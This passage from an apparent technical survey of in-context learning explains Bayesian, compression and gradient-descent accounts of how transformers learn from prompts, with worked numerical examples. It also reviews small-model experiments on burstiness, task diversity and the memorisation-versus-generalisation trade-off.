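The review example assumed that prompts resemble training documents, but few-shot prompts often don't. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether the Bayesian argument still holds for such prompts. Their example is a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then stops after "Marie Curie was". A biography on the web typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt goes from a nationality straight to another person's name, which is rare in biographies.

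"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models training text with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves through a chain of unseen states, each of which emits a token, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A latent concept, such as "biography", sets the transition probabilities. Each training document has one concept throughout, so a network must infer the concept from the early sentences to predict the later ones well. In a prompt, every example comes from the same concept $\theta^*$, but each starts afresh after a delimiter such as a line break.

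For a prompt with $n$ examples $S_n$ and a test input $x$, the weight of a rival concept $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ is

$$\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Suppose the tokens inside each example lower the rival's log weight by 0.5 nats, and the unusual transition between examples raises it by 0.2. Then $r_n$ is about −0.3, and after 20 examples the rival's weight has fallen to $e^{-6}$, or about 1/400, of its starting value. If the transition raised the log weight by 0.6 nats instead, $r_n$ would be about 0.1, and the rival's weight would grow with more examples.

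Xie and colleagues turned this into a condition, which they call distinguishability. For every rival concept, the evidence from the $k$ tokens of an example must exceed the largest error that the breaks between examples can introduce:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

When the condition holds, the model's top answer provably converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples grows without limit. When some alternatives are too similar to $\theta^*$ to satisfy it, the remaining error still falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ under further assumptions, so longer examples help. The sum runs over the tokens of the input as well as the label, so a demonstration's input alone can help identify the task. This is relevant to later experiments in which researchers gave models wrong labels.

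The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the network reproduces the training distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept is one of those in training, and that every hidden transition has nonzero probability under that concept. The main result also holds only in the limit as the number of examples grows to infinity, so it doesn't give an error rate for a prompt with ten examples.

To test whether imperfect networks would do the same, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. They trained small transformers on it, as well as LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, but it stayed flat when the training text had only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the transitions in the training text were random, so exposure to many different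 transitions did not make up for a lack of long-range structure.

The trained transformers also had some of GPT-3's weaknesses. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In one setting, the first few examples lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level before further examples raised it, a pattern similar to GPT-3's results on LAMBADA. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. This theory therefore explains task recognition well, but it explains GPT-3's success at removing inserted symbols from words only if the training text contained something close to that task.

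### Learning as compression

Code length gives a second way to describe the ideal predictor. An event with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it. In the review example, the flipped labels take fewer bits as the predictor adapts: 2.47 for the first, 1.00 for the second, 0.29 for the third and 0.17 for the fourth. Encoding each item with a model fitted to the items before it is called prequential coding.

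Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, pointed out that the total next-token loss over a series of examples *is* a prequential code length. If $T$ is the learning procedure and $T(d_{1:i})$ the model it produces from the first $i$ items of a dataset $D$, then

$$L_{\text{preq}}(D;T)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}-\log_2 p_{T(d_{1:i})}(d_{i+1})$$

In a transformer, the weights determine the procedure $T$, and the activations hold the model that $T$ has fitted so far. Training the weights to lower the loss across many sequences therefore amounts to searching for a procedure that learns from few examples.

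They connected this to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The shortest description of a large dataset has a part that describes the process behind the data and a part that describes the data given that process:

$$K(D)=K(p)-\log_2 p(D)$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Ordinary training lowers only the second term, so a network can memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. A procedure with a short prequential code keeps the whole sum low, so the models it fits should be both accurate and simple. This link between short codes and good models is less exact than the identity between loss and code length. It requires training the procedure on many different tasks, since the procedure could otherwise memorise one dataset, and it extends to a new task only if the procedure generalises to that task. Elmoznino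 and colleagues found that current networks can underfit and can fail on novel tasks.

"Simple" here also means simple *relative to the training text*. Because the ideal predictor's probability for a text is a sum over tasks, it is at least as large as the contribution of the true task, and so

$$-\log_2 p(D)\le-\log_2 p(D\mid\theta)-\log_2 p(\theta)$$

Not knowing the task in advance adds at most $-\log_2 p(\theta)$ bits to the total prediction loss, however long the prompt. For flipped labels the limit is 3.32 bits, and the first three demonstrations account for 3.30 of them. For ordinary labels it is 0.15 bits. The limit is higher for flipped labels because that rule is rarer, not because it takes longer to state. With $N$ equally common tasks the limit is $\log_2 N$ bits in total, or $\log_2(N)/\tau$ per item over $\tau$ items. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports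 an error bound of the same form for a mixture of transformers.

None of this explains how a model could handle a task that never appeared as a whole in training. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, offered an answer based on grammar. They assume that writers produce documents by combining and reusing a stock of operations. One operation might link a country to its capital, and another might repeat a phrase for each item in a list. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, a repeated operation is a much shorter explanation than coincidence. A predictor that favours the shorter explanation will give the next country's capital, even if no training document contained such a list.

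They proved a bound on the number of mistakes. For a task $\phi$ and a prompt that grows to $n$ examples, the total number of wrong answers along the way, averaged over random choices of inputs, is at most of order

$$R_n+D[\tau_\phi]$$

The description length $D[\tau_\phi]$ is the number of grammatical steps needed to express the task, which is 2 for capitals in the paper's example. The iteration complexity $R_n$ is the extra cost of repeating an operation $n$ times. If the grammar has a simple loop, $R_n$ stays constant, so the total number of mistakes stays bounded and the error *rate* falls to zero. In an ordinary context-free grammar, where separate branches cannot share information, $R_n$ is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Natural languages have suitable constructions, such as lists and the omission of a repeated verb.

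This account fits GPT-3's results better than one with a fixed set of tasks, because it allows new combinations and predicts that tasks with longer descriptions need more examples. But the bound omits constants that could be large, and it applies to an idealised predictor with unlimited data and capacity. Under the bound, difficulty also depends on the operations available in the training text. Reversing a word is easy to describe in a programming language, but GPT-3 could not learn it from 100 examples.

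### Do real models behave as Bayesian learners?

These results concern perfect predictors. To test real ones, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The learner's prediction should not change, on average, after it generates some data of its own and adds them to the context, because it has received no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

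$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k\ge1$$

The review example satisfies this condition. After one flipped demonstration, the probability of a flipped answer is 0.50. If the model then generates a label itself, that label is equally likely to be flipped or ordinary. A flipped label raises the probability that the next one is flipped to 0.82, and an ordinary label lowers it back to 0.18, so the average is still 0.50.

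Falck and colleagues gave models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families a series of random data, had them continue it many times, and compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model. In the simplest test, the data were 50 zeros and ones, like flips of a biased coin. Over continuations of 25 items, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 often did not. Deviations were more frequent over 100 items. When the data were 100 numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test, and GPT-3.5 did so in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

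Falck and colleagues also tested the models' uncertainty. A Bayesian learner's estimates should become less spread out at a known rate as data accumulate. Those of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 narrowed too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the Bayesian hypothesis. They warned against uses such as having a language model fill in results for patients a clinical trial has not yet observed, because the forecast could depend on the order in which the model fills them in.

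Defenders of the Bayesian account have several replies, some from the same paper. A trained network can only approximate Bayes' rule, and errors build up when it continues from its own output. A network with a 1 per cent chance of straying at each step has a 22 per cent chance of straying within 25 steps and 63 per cent within 100. Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short for this reason, but the normal-distribution test failed at 50 steps, so accumulated error may not be the only cause. On the coin data, the base model GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, so post-training may have moved the later models away from the behaviour that next-token training produced.

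A more basic reply is that ordinary text is not exchangeable. A predictor could follow Bayes' rule perfectly over documents in which order matters, such as those of Xie and colleagues, and still fail this test, because its prior allows for trends and changes of topic. Bayes' rule could then still describe the model, but the model's probabilities would be wrong for a user whose data have no order.

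The tests were also small and artificial. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, instead used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a settled average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Answering one question repeatedly is also very different from learning a task from demonstrations.

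Researchers still use the Bayesian account. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies it to large models, with latent concepts in the role of tasks. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats it as an assumption that does not hold on its own, and filters out generated data that violate it. The evidence so far suggests that Bayes' rule describes fairly well how demonstrations shift a model's answers, but does not reliably predict the exact probabilities.

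### Gradient descent inside attention

The Bayesian account describes the network's outputs. Researchers have separately studied what computation could produce them, and the best-known proposal is that attention carries out gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks.

Take the rule $y=wx$ with an unknown slope $w$. Given $n$ demonstrations, the squared error and its gradient are

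$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

Starting from $w=0$, one step of size $\eta$ against the gradient gives $w_1=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$. The prediction for a query $x_q$ is then

$$\hat y=w_1x_q=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\,x_q)$$

The right-hand side has the form of an attention head without the softmax, the exponential step that turns scores into weights that add up to one. Each input $x_i$ is a key, the output $y_i$ is its value, and $x_q$ is the query. The head multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds the results.

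With demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the gradient at a slope of zero is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. One step gives a slope of 2 and a prediction of 6. The attention head computes the same prediction without computing a slope, using the sum 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed this construction, in which each further layer performs another step of gradient descent. The paper also reported strong evidence that attention-only transformers learn the construction when trained on simple regression tasks.

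A single step of fixed size is crude, though. The answer above was right because 0.2 happens to suit these two demonstrations. Repeating the first demonstration adds no information but raises the prediction to 7.2. A second step brings it to 5.76, and more steps bring it closer to 6. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a faster method, which also takes into account how the gradient changes with $w$. In this example, such a method would divide the sum of the $y_ix_i$ by the sum of the $x_i^2$, giving a slope of 12/6 = 2 even with the repeated demonstration. So even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm a transformer learns.

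The bigger dispute is about language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that models trained on natural text differ from the construction, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other. The construction leaves out the softmax, which standard transformers use. Its sum also does not depend on the order of the demonstrations, whereas real models' answers can.

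*A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises the format of the input. The construction packs $x_i$ and $y_i$ into a single position, but in a real prompt the label comes several tokens after the review. An earlier layer would have to bring them together before attention could treat them as a pair. A film review also has no obvious counterpart to the number $x_i$. A network could run something like regression on its internal representation of the review, but the derivation provides no evidence that it does.

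### Context as a change of weights

A prompt can have the same effect on a model's output as a change to its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an exact version of this for a broad class of networks. In each layer of a transformer, attention passes its output to a second network, whose first operation is to multiply that output by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query token without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. Removing the context and adding the following matrix to $W$ leaves the layer's output unchanged:

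$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the new weights by $a$ confirms the formula. Since $a^\top a=\lVert a\rVert^2$, the result is $Wa+W(a_C-a)=Wa_C$, which is what the layer would have computed with the context in place. For example, if $W$ is the single row $(1,3)$, with $a=(2,0)$ and $a_C=(2,1)$, the output with the context is 2 + 3 = 5. The formula gives $\Delta W=(1.5,0)$, and applying the changed row $(2.5,3)$ to $a$ also gives 5.

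The change has rank 1, so every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the same vector, $a$. Many matrices would have the same effect on the output, and this one is the smallest. In a full transformer, where connections also carry information around each layer, the equivalent change includes a vector as well as a matrix.

Dherin and colleagues also rewrote the effect of successive context tokens as a series of gradient steps. This resembles the earlier proposal, but they point out that the form is a matter of algebra, since any series of changes to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The loss matches the task only in special cases, such as linear attention with particular weights, where they recovered the least-squares step derived above.

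An identity of this kind can't explain why the context helps, because it also holds when the context does harm. It applies to any prompt, including one full of wrong answers, and to an untrained network with random weights. In each case the formula gives a matrix that reproduces the network's output. Computing the matrix requires $a_C$, which comes from running attention over the context. The matrix also depends on the query, so the next token needs a different one. An explanation would have to show why training leads to attention outputs that shift in a *useful* direction, but the identity takes those outputs as given.

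The paper's experiments give more evidence about how useful the implied weight changes are, though only for small transformers trained on linear regression. These changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples, and both lowered the test error in similar ways. Dherin and colleagues also fitted a single weight change to many queries at once. When fitted to 100 queries, it came close to the effect of the full context on new queries. If this worked in large language models, developers could store a long prompt as a small adjustment to the weights.

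### From a proof to a trained model

The results about ideal predictors apply to a network that has fitted its training text perfectly. Real networks come close on average, but few-shot prompts make up so little of that text that a network's performance on them barely affects the average. Suppose one label in a million follows an unusual convention, and a network's loss on each of those is 5 nats too high. Its average loss per label rises by only 0.000005 nats. In practice, too, a network with a lower average loss can be worse at learning from the prompt. On one version of the artificial text used by Xie and colleagues, their largest transformer had a slightly lower validation loss than the LSTM, 1.33 against 1.35, but got only 85 per cent of the in-context answers right, while the LSTM got 96 per cent.

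Constructions show that some setting of a transformer's weights would carry out an algorithm. Whether training finds such a setting is a separate question, as Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observed in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*. No proof answers this question for language models trained on web text, because nobody has an exact description of the distribution of that text.

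Matching a model's answers to a theory is also weaker evidence than it looks, since different theories can predict the same answers. Suppose that, for the earlier demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs contain noise of variance 1. The Bayesian estimate of the slope is 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 5. One gradient step from zero with a step size of 1/6 also gives 5. Either theory could describe a model that answered 5, and both could be true, since the network might use gradient descent to approximate Bayes' rule.

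The two predictions differ on other prompts. If the first demonstration appears twice, the Bayesian prediction rises to 5.14, while a gradient step of the same size as before gives 6. Such comparisons require a known prior over tasks, which researchers have only when they generate the training data themselves.

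## Small models trained from scratch

The mathematical accounts all assume something about the training text, such as that each document keeps to one task. Finding out which properties of the text matter can mean training a model dozens of times, which takes too much compute for a large language model but is practical for a small network trained on artificial data.

### Bursts and rare items

Words in ordinary text come in bursts. An unusual surname may be missing from almost every document and then appear ten times in one. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether training on data with this pattern leads a transformer to use its context. Their data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight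 images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict.

Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either store the label in its weights (in-weights learning) or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy the label beside it. Copying worked reliably only in "bursty" sequences, where the final character appeared three times among the eight characters before it. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not simply give the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random.

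Two tests distinguished in-context learning from in-weights learning. The in-context test gave the network four examples each of two characters that were absent from training, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so it could learn the labels only from the context. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. In the in-weights test, the final character did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the network had to remember its label from training. Chance accuracy was about 1 in 1,600.

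Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With 90 per cent of the sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored images brought it to 12,800. It also improved when each character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a document. More varied drawings of each character also helped. This surprised Chan and colleagues, since variation makes the task harder, but it hindered memorising more than it hindered copying.

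In all these experiments, gaining one ability weakened the other, whereas large language models clearly have both. Chan and colleagues obtained both by making some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the $x$-th most common character proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0$ all characters are equally common, and the network learned only from context. With a strong skew it memorised the common characters and lost in-context learning. At $\alpha=1$, roughly the value for natural languages, it did well at both. The ten most common of 12,800 characters then make up about 29 per cent of the data, compared with 0.08 per cent at $\alpha=0$, so memorising them helps, while using the context still helps with the many rare ones. Chan and colleagues call the agreement with natural language a coincidence and warn that the best value may differ in other training set-ups.

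Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never rose above chance on Chan's in-context test, even with as many weights as the transformers and a wide search over training settings. But Xie and colleagues trained an LSTM on artificial text, and it learned from context better than their transformers did. Whether a recurrent network can learn from context therefore seems to depend on the task. Chan's task requires looking up one particular earlier item, which attention does directly.

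### Learning a rule instead of copying a label

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, tested a harder use of context than copying the label of a matching image. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on the standard regression task. Each sequence had its own hidden rule $y=w^\top x$, where $w$ was a list of 20 random numbers. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, recovers such a rule exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

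Memorising the training rules cannot explain the network's accuracy on test rules. The network was trained on 32 million rules, but predicting with the closest of these to each test rule would still give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 rules, using the closest one would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the network did almost as well as before.

The same method worked for more complicated rules. Given 100 examples from a random decision tree, a transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12. The error of XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees, was 0.62, or 0.31 when it received the inputs in a more convenient form. The transformer had an advantage because it had trained on trees from the same distribution as the test, whereas XGBoost is a general-purpose tool.

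The network learned a less general method than least squares. It predicted accurately when the examples came from one region of the input space and the query from another, with an error of 0.004 after 40 examples. But when Garg and colleagues tripled the size of all the inputs, the error rose to 0.58, although the rule was still linear and least squares would have been unaffected. They left open whether large language models learn from examples similarly.

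### How many training tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of rules. Before training, they fixed $M$ rules, each a list of eight random numbers. They generated each training sequence from one of these rules, with up to 16 noisy examples per sequence. They compared the network's predictions with those of two ideal predictors.

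The first ideal predictor memorises. It is the Bayesian weighted average over tasks, with the $M$ training rules as the only candidates:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad a_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\left(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The second predictor generalises. It assumes that any rule is possible, with small numbers likelier than large ones, and uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

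$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Suppose each rule is a single slope, training contained only slopes 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. A prompt then gives the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), which come from a slope of 5, so the correct output for an input of 3 is 15. The memorising predictor uses a slope of 3, the closer of its two slopes, and predicts 9. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 25/5.25, or 4.76, and predicts 14.3. More examples would bring ridge regression closer to 15, but the memorising predictor would stay at 9.

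The memorising predictor is the best possible on the training rules, so the training loss favours it. With up to about 64 rules, the network closely matched this predictor and did badly on new rules. With more rules, the network moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new rules than the memorising predictor, but it lost some accuracy on the rules it had trained on.

Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by keeping the number of rules fixed and giving the network more sequences from each. The extra data moved the network towards memorising when there were up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) rules, and towards ridge regression when there were $2^{15}$ or more. For a smaller network, the threshold was about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 rules.

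Garg and colleagues found that 10,000 rules were nearly as good as an unlimited supply, even though each rule had 20 numbers instead of eight. Their result need not conflict with this threshold, because they measured the error after a fixed amount of training, while the threshold marks the direction in which further training takes the network. A network trained on fewer rules than the threshold can still do well on new rules for a time.

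Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it differs from Bayesian prediction with a prior limited to the $M$ training rules. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior covers every possible rule. The result therefore contradicts the idea that a network uses the distribution of its training tasks as its prior, but not the broader idea that its answers resemble Bayesian inference.

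### Four strategies in one small transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined how such a network changes during training. Their data came from Markov chains, which work like the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues except that the network receives the states themselves. Each chain had 10 states and its own table of transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues generated $K$ tables at random, kept them fixed, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. They tested generalisation on sequences from new chains.

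The network could use four strategies, which Park and colleagues had already identified in this setting in 2024. A generalising network estimates probabilities from the sequence alone. It can count single states, or it can count pairs, meaning which state follows which:

$$\hat p_{\text{single}}(\tau)=\frac{n_\tau+1}{n+10},\qquad \hat p_{\text{pair}}(\tau\mid\mu)=\frac{m_{\tau\mu}+1}{n_\mu+10}$$

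Here $n$ is the length of the sequence so far, $n_\tau$ is the number of times state $\tau$ has occurred, and $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of times $\tau$ has followed the current state $\mu$, out of $n_\mu$ occasions. A memorising network stores all $K$ tables in its weights. It can identify which chain produced the sequence from the frequencies of single states or of pairs of states, and it then looks up that chain's transition probabilities.

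Suppose that after 200 states, state 4 has occurred 29 times. The current state, 7, has occurred 20 times before, and state 4 followed it 10 of those times. Single-state counting gives state 4 a probability of 30/210, or 0.14. Pair counting gives 11/30, or 0.37. If the true probability of moving from 7 to 4 is 0.5 and the chain was in the training data, a memorising network that has identified the chain gives exactly 0.5.

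In the terms used earlier, memorising is task recognition and pair counting is task learning. Both improve as the context grows, so we can't tell which one a model is using just because its score rises with longer prompts. But recognition needs less context. With 128 chains, the ideal pair-based memoriser nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states, while ideal pair counting needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

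Which strategies the network went through depended on $K$:

| Number of chains | Strategies in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Single-state counting, then memorising from single states, then memorising from pairs |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Single-state counting, then pair counting, then memorising from pairs |
| Above about 7,000 | Single-state counting, then pair counting |

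The switch to pair counting was abrupt. Pair counting requires two attention heads in successive layers, which together are called an induction head. Neither head is of much use without the other, so the loss barely falls until both have partly formed.

### The two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold, at about 94 chains, as a race. Pair counting takes about the same time to develop however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer when there are more tables to store. A simplified model shows why the first strategy to develop tends to exclude the other. Suppose two parts of the network give the correct next state probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, and the output is a mixture:

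$$p=g\,p_a+(1-g)\,p_b$$

Training raises $g$ whenever $p_a$ is larger than $p_b$. The training signal is scaled by $g$ for part $a$ and by $1-g$ for part $b$. Once $g$ reaches 0.8, the signal for part $b$ is scaled by 0.2, so part $b$ improves slowly even if it would have been the better predictor in the end.

The experiments support this explanation. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some developed pair counting early, while others still had not after 50,000 training steps. In another experiment, they slowed the learning of one component of pair counting without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. The threshold therefore depends on the speed of learning as well as on the data.

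The upper threshold appears to be a storage limit. With too many chains, the network cannot hold all the tables and retrieve the right one. In a simplified version of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into probabilities cut the limit by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the 94, because no finite training run can prove that a network will never memorise. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from how the time until memorising grows with $K$. A second estimate, from the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000.

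Between the thresholds, the network first learns to count pairs but later shifts to memorising. Memorising predicts the training chains better, so continued training can still lower the loss by gradually building the stored tables. The network then gets better on its training chains and worse on new ones, as in ordinary overfitting. Above the upper threshold, the network can't store enough tables to make memorising worthwhile, so it continues to count pairs.

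### Why in-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some of their networks learned from context at first and later relied on their weights. Singh and colleagues studied this in 2023 in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Either strategy could give correct answers on their training data, as on Chan's. In-context learning appeared and then faded while the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have shown the change. Penalising large weights seemed to make the ability last longer.

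In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that the strategy that replaced in-context learning during training was a hybrid of in-weights and in-context learning. The network recalled a label from its weights but used the context to narrow down which labels were possible. The hybrid competed with in-context learning but also shared some of its components. In their set-up, in-context learning could not develop quickly without the slow growth of the hybrid that later replaced it. Singh and colleagues used a simple mathematical model of this interaction to find a set-up in which in-context learning persisted.

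Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked for a more general reason why a network would generalise first and memorise later. They trained transformers on linear regression, classification, and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. In all three, the network's predictions moved between those of a memorising predictor and those of a generalising one as the number of tasks and the length of training changed.

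Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch to memorising as a trade-off between fit and complexity. A memorising predictor fits the training tasks better, but it is more complex because it must describe each task separately. Early in training there is little evidence for the better fit, so the simpler predictor is preferable. The evidence accumulates with more data and can eventually outweigh the added complexity. As a rough illustration, suppose memorising adds 1,000 units of complexity and improves the fit by 0.01 units per training sequence. It becomes preferable after 100,000 sequences. With twice as many tasks, the added complexity might be 2,000 units. The improvement in fit would also be smaller, say 0.008 units per sequence, because a larger sample of tasks is closer to the full range, and the switch would come after 250,000 sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time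 to the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

They turned this into a formula with three adjustable parameters that treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. Without using the networks' weights, the formula matched the outputs of trained networks almost perfectly, including under conditions they had not used to fit it. But it takes the two predictors as given, and researchers can write these down only when they know how the data arose. It also explains little about cases such as Gibson's 64 networks, where the number of tasks was the same and the outcome depended on chance. Near a threshold, the speed of learning seems to matter as well as the balance of fit and complexity.

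### When more tasks do not help

In these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied what happens when the distributions differ. For a simplified attention layer that learns linear regression, they derived the exact error on new tasks in the limit of very large problems. Part of this error depends on how much the test tasks vary in the same directions as the training tasks.

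A cruder measure that they use for intuition shows the idea. Let $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ be the covariance matrices of the two sets of tasks, which record how much the rules vary in each of $d$ directions, and take

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right)$$

Suppose rules can vary in two directions, and the training rules have a variance of 1.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the test rules have the same variances, the measure is 1. If they vary only in the first direction, with a variance of 2, it is 0.53. If they vary only in the second, again with a variance of 2, it is 10, because the training rules varied little in that direction.

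Adding training tasks lowered the error when the training and test tasks matched well, but could raise it when they matched badly, because the network adapted more closely to the wrong distribution. Letey and colleagues also found that training on the test distribution itself was sometimes not the best choice. Their exact measure also predicted how well ordinary transformers performed on linear regression. The number of tasks, which Raventós and Gibson varied, therefore does not fully describe diversity.

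### From artificial data to language models

These experiments can establish causes because the researchers chose the data. Chan and colleagues kept the network and the training loss the same, changed only how often characters recurred, and saw in-context learning appear or disappear. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a text's properties and the abilities of a model trained on it. The result applies to the kind of network and data they used.

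The numerical thresholds are hard to apply to models trained on web text. They ranged from 94 to more than 16,000 across these studies and depended on the details of training. Raventós and colleagues found that more layers, wider embeddings or rules with more dimensions raised their threshold, and that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. No one can count the tasks in web text, either. Translation from Romanian could be one task or thousands, and it shares much with translation from Italian, whereas the artificial rules were independent of one another. At the threshold in their main experiment, each rule had appeared nearly 8,000 times in training, and many tasks on the web must be far rarer.

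Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from small models to large ones. In the regression experiments, a larger network needed more tasks before it generalised, presumably because it could memorise more. But the largest of the eight GPT-3 models was by far the best at removing inserted symbols from words. Read literally, the regression result would suggest that it should have been the worst at new tasks, since all eight models trained on the same text.

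In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested one possible cause of in-context learning in real text. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "born in Lima" and, a few sentences later, "born in Oslo". They detected these pairs by checking whether training a model on one phrase improved its prediction of the other. Removing the pairs from the training text damaged in-context learning far more than removing text at random, and the damage remained when they set aside plain repetition of the same words. This supports the proposal by Brown and colleagues that repeated small tasks within documents teach a model to use its context. However, the detection method favours this result, because it selects phrases that help predict each other, whatever the reason.

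A trade-off like Chan's also appears when developers train existing language models further. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translation and on turning questions into database queries, with worked examples in each training prompt. When the examples were random, the models learned the task in their weights but gradually stopped using the context. On translation, a closely related example in the prompt then helped them so little that they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. When the examples were always similar to the query, the models kept using them, but they did worse on translation queries with no close match and were more likely to copy irrelevant answers. Mixing similar and random examples largely preserved both abilities. All four models could already learn from context before fine-tuning, so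 the experiment shows what maintains this ability, not what first produces it.

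## Models trained on other data or by other objectives

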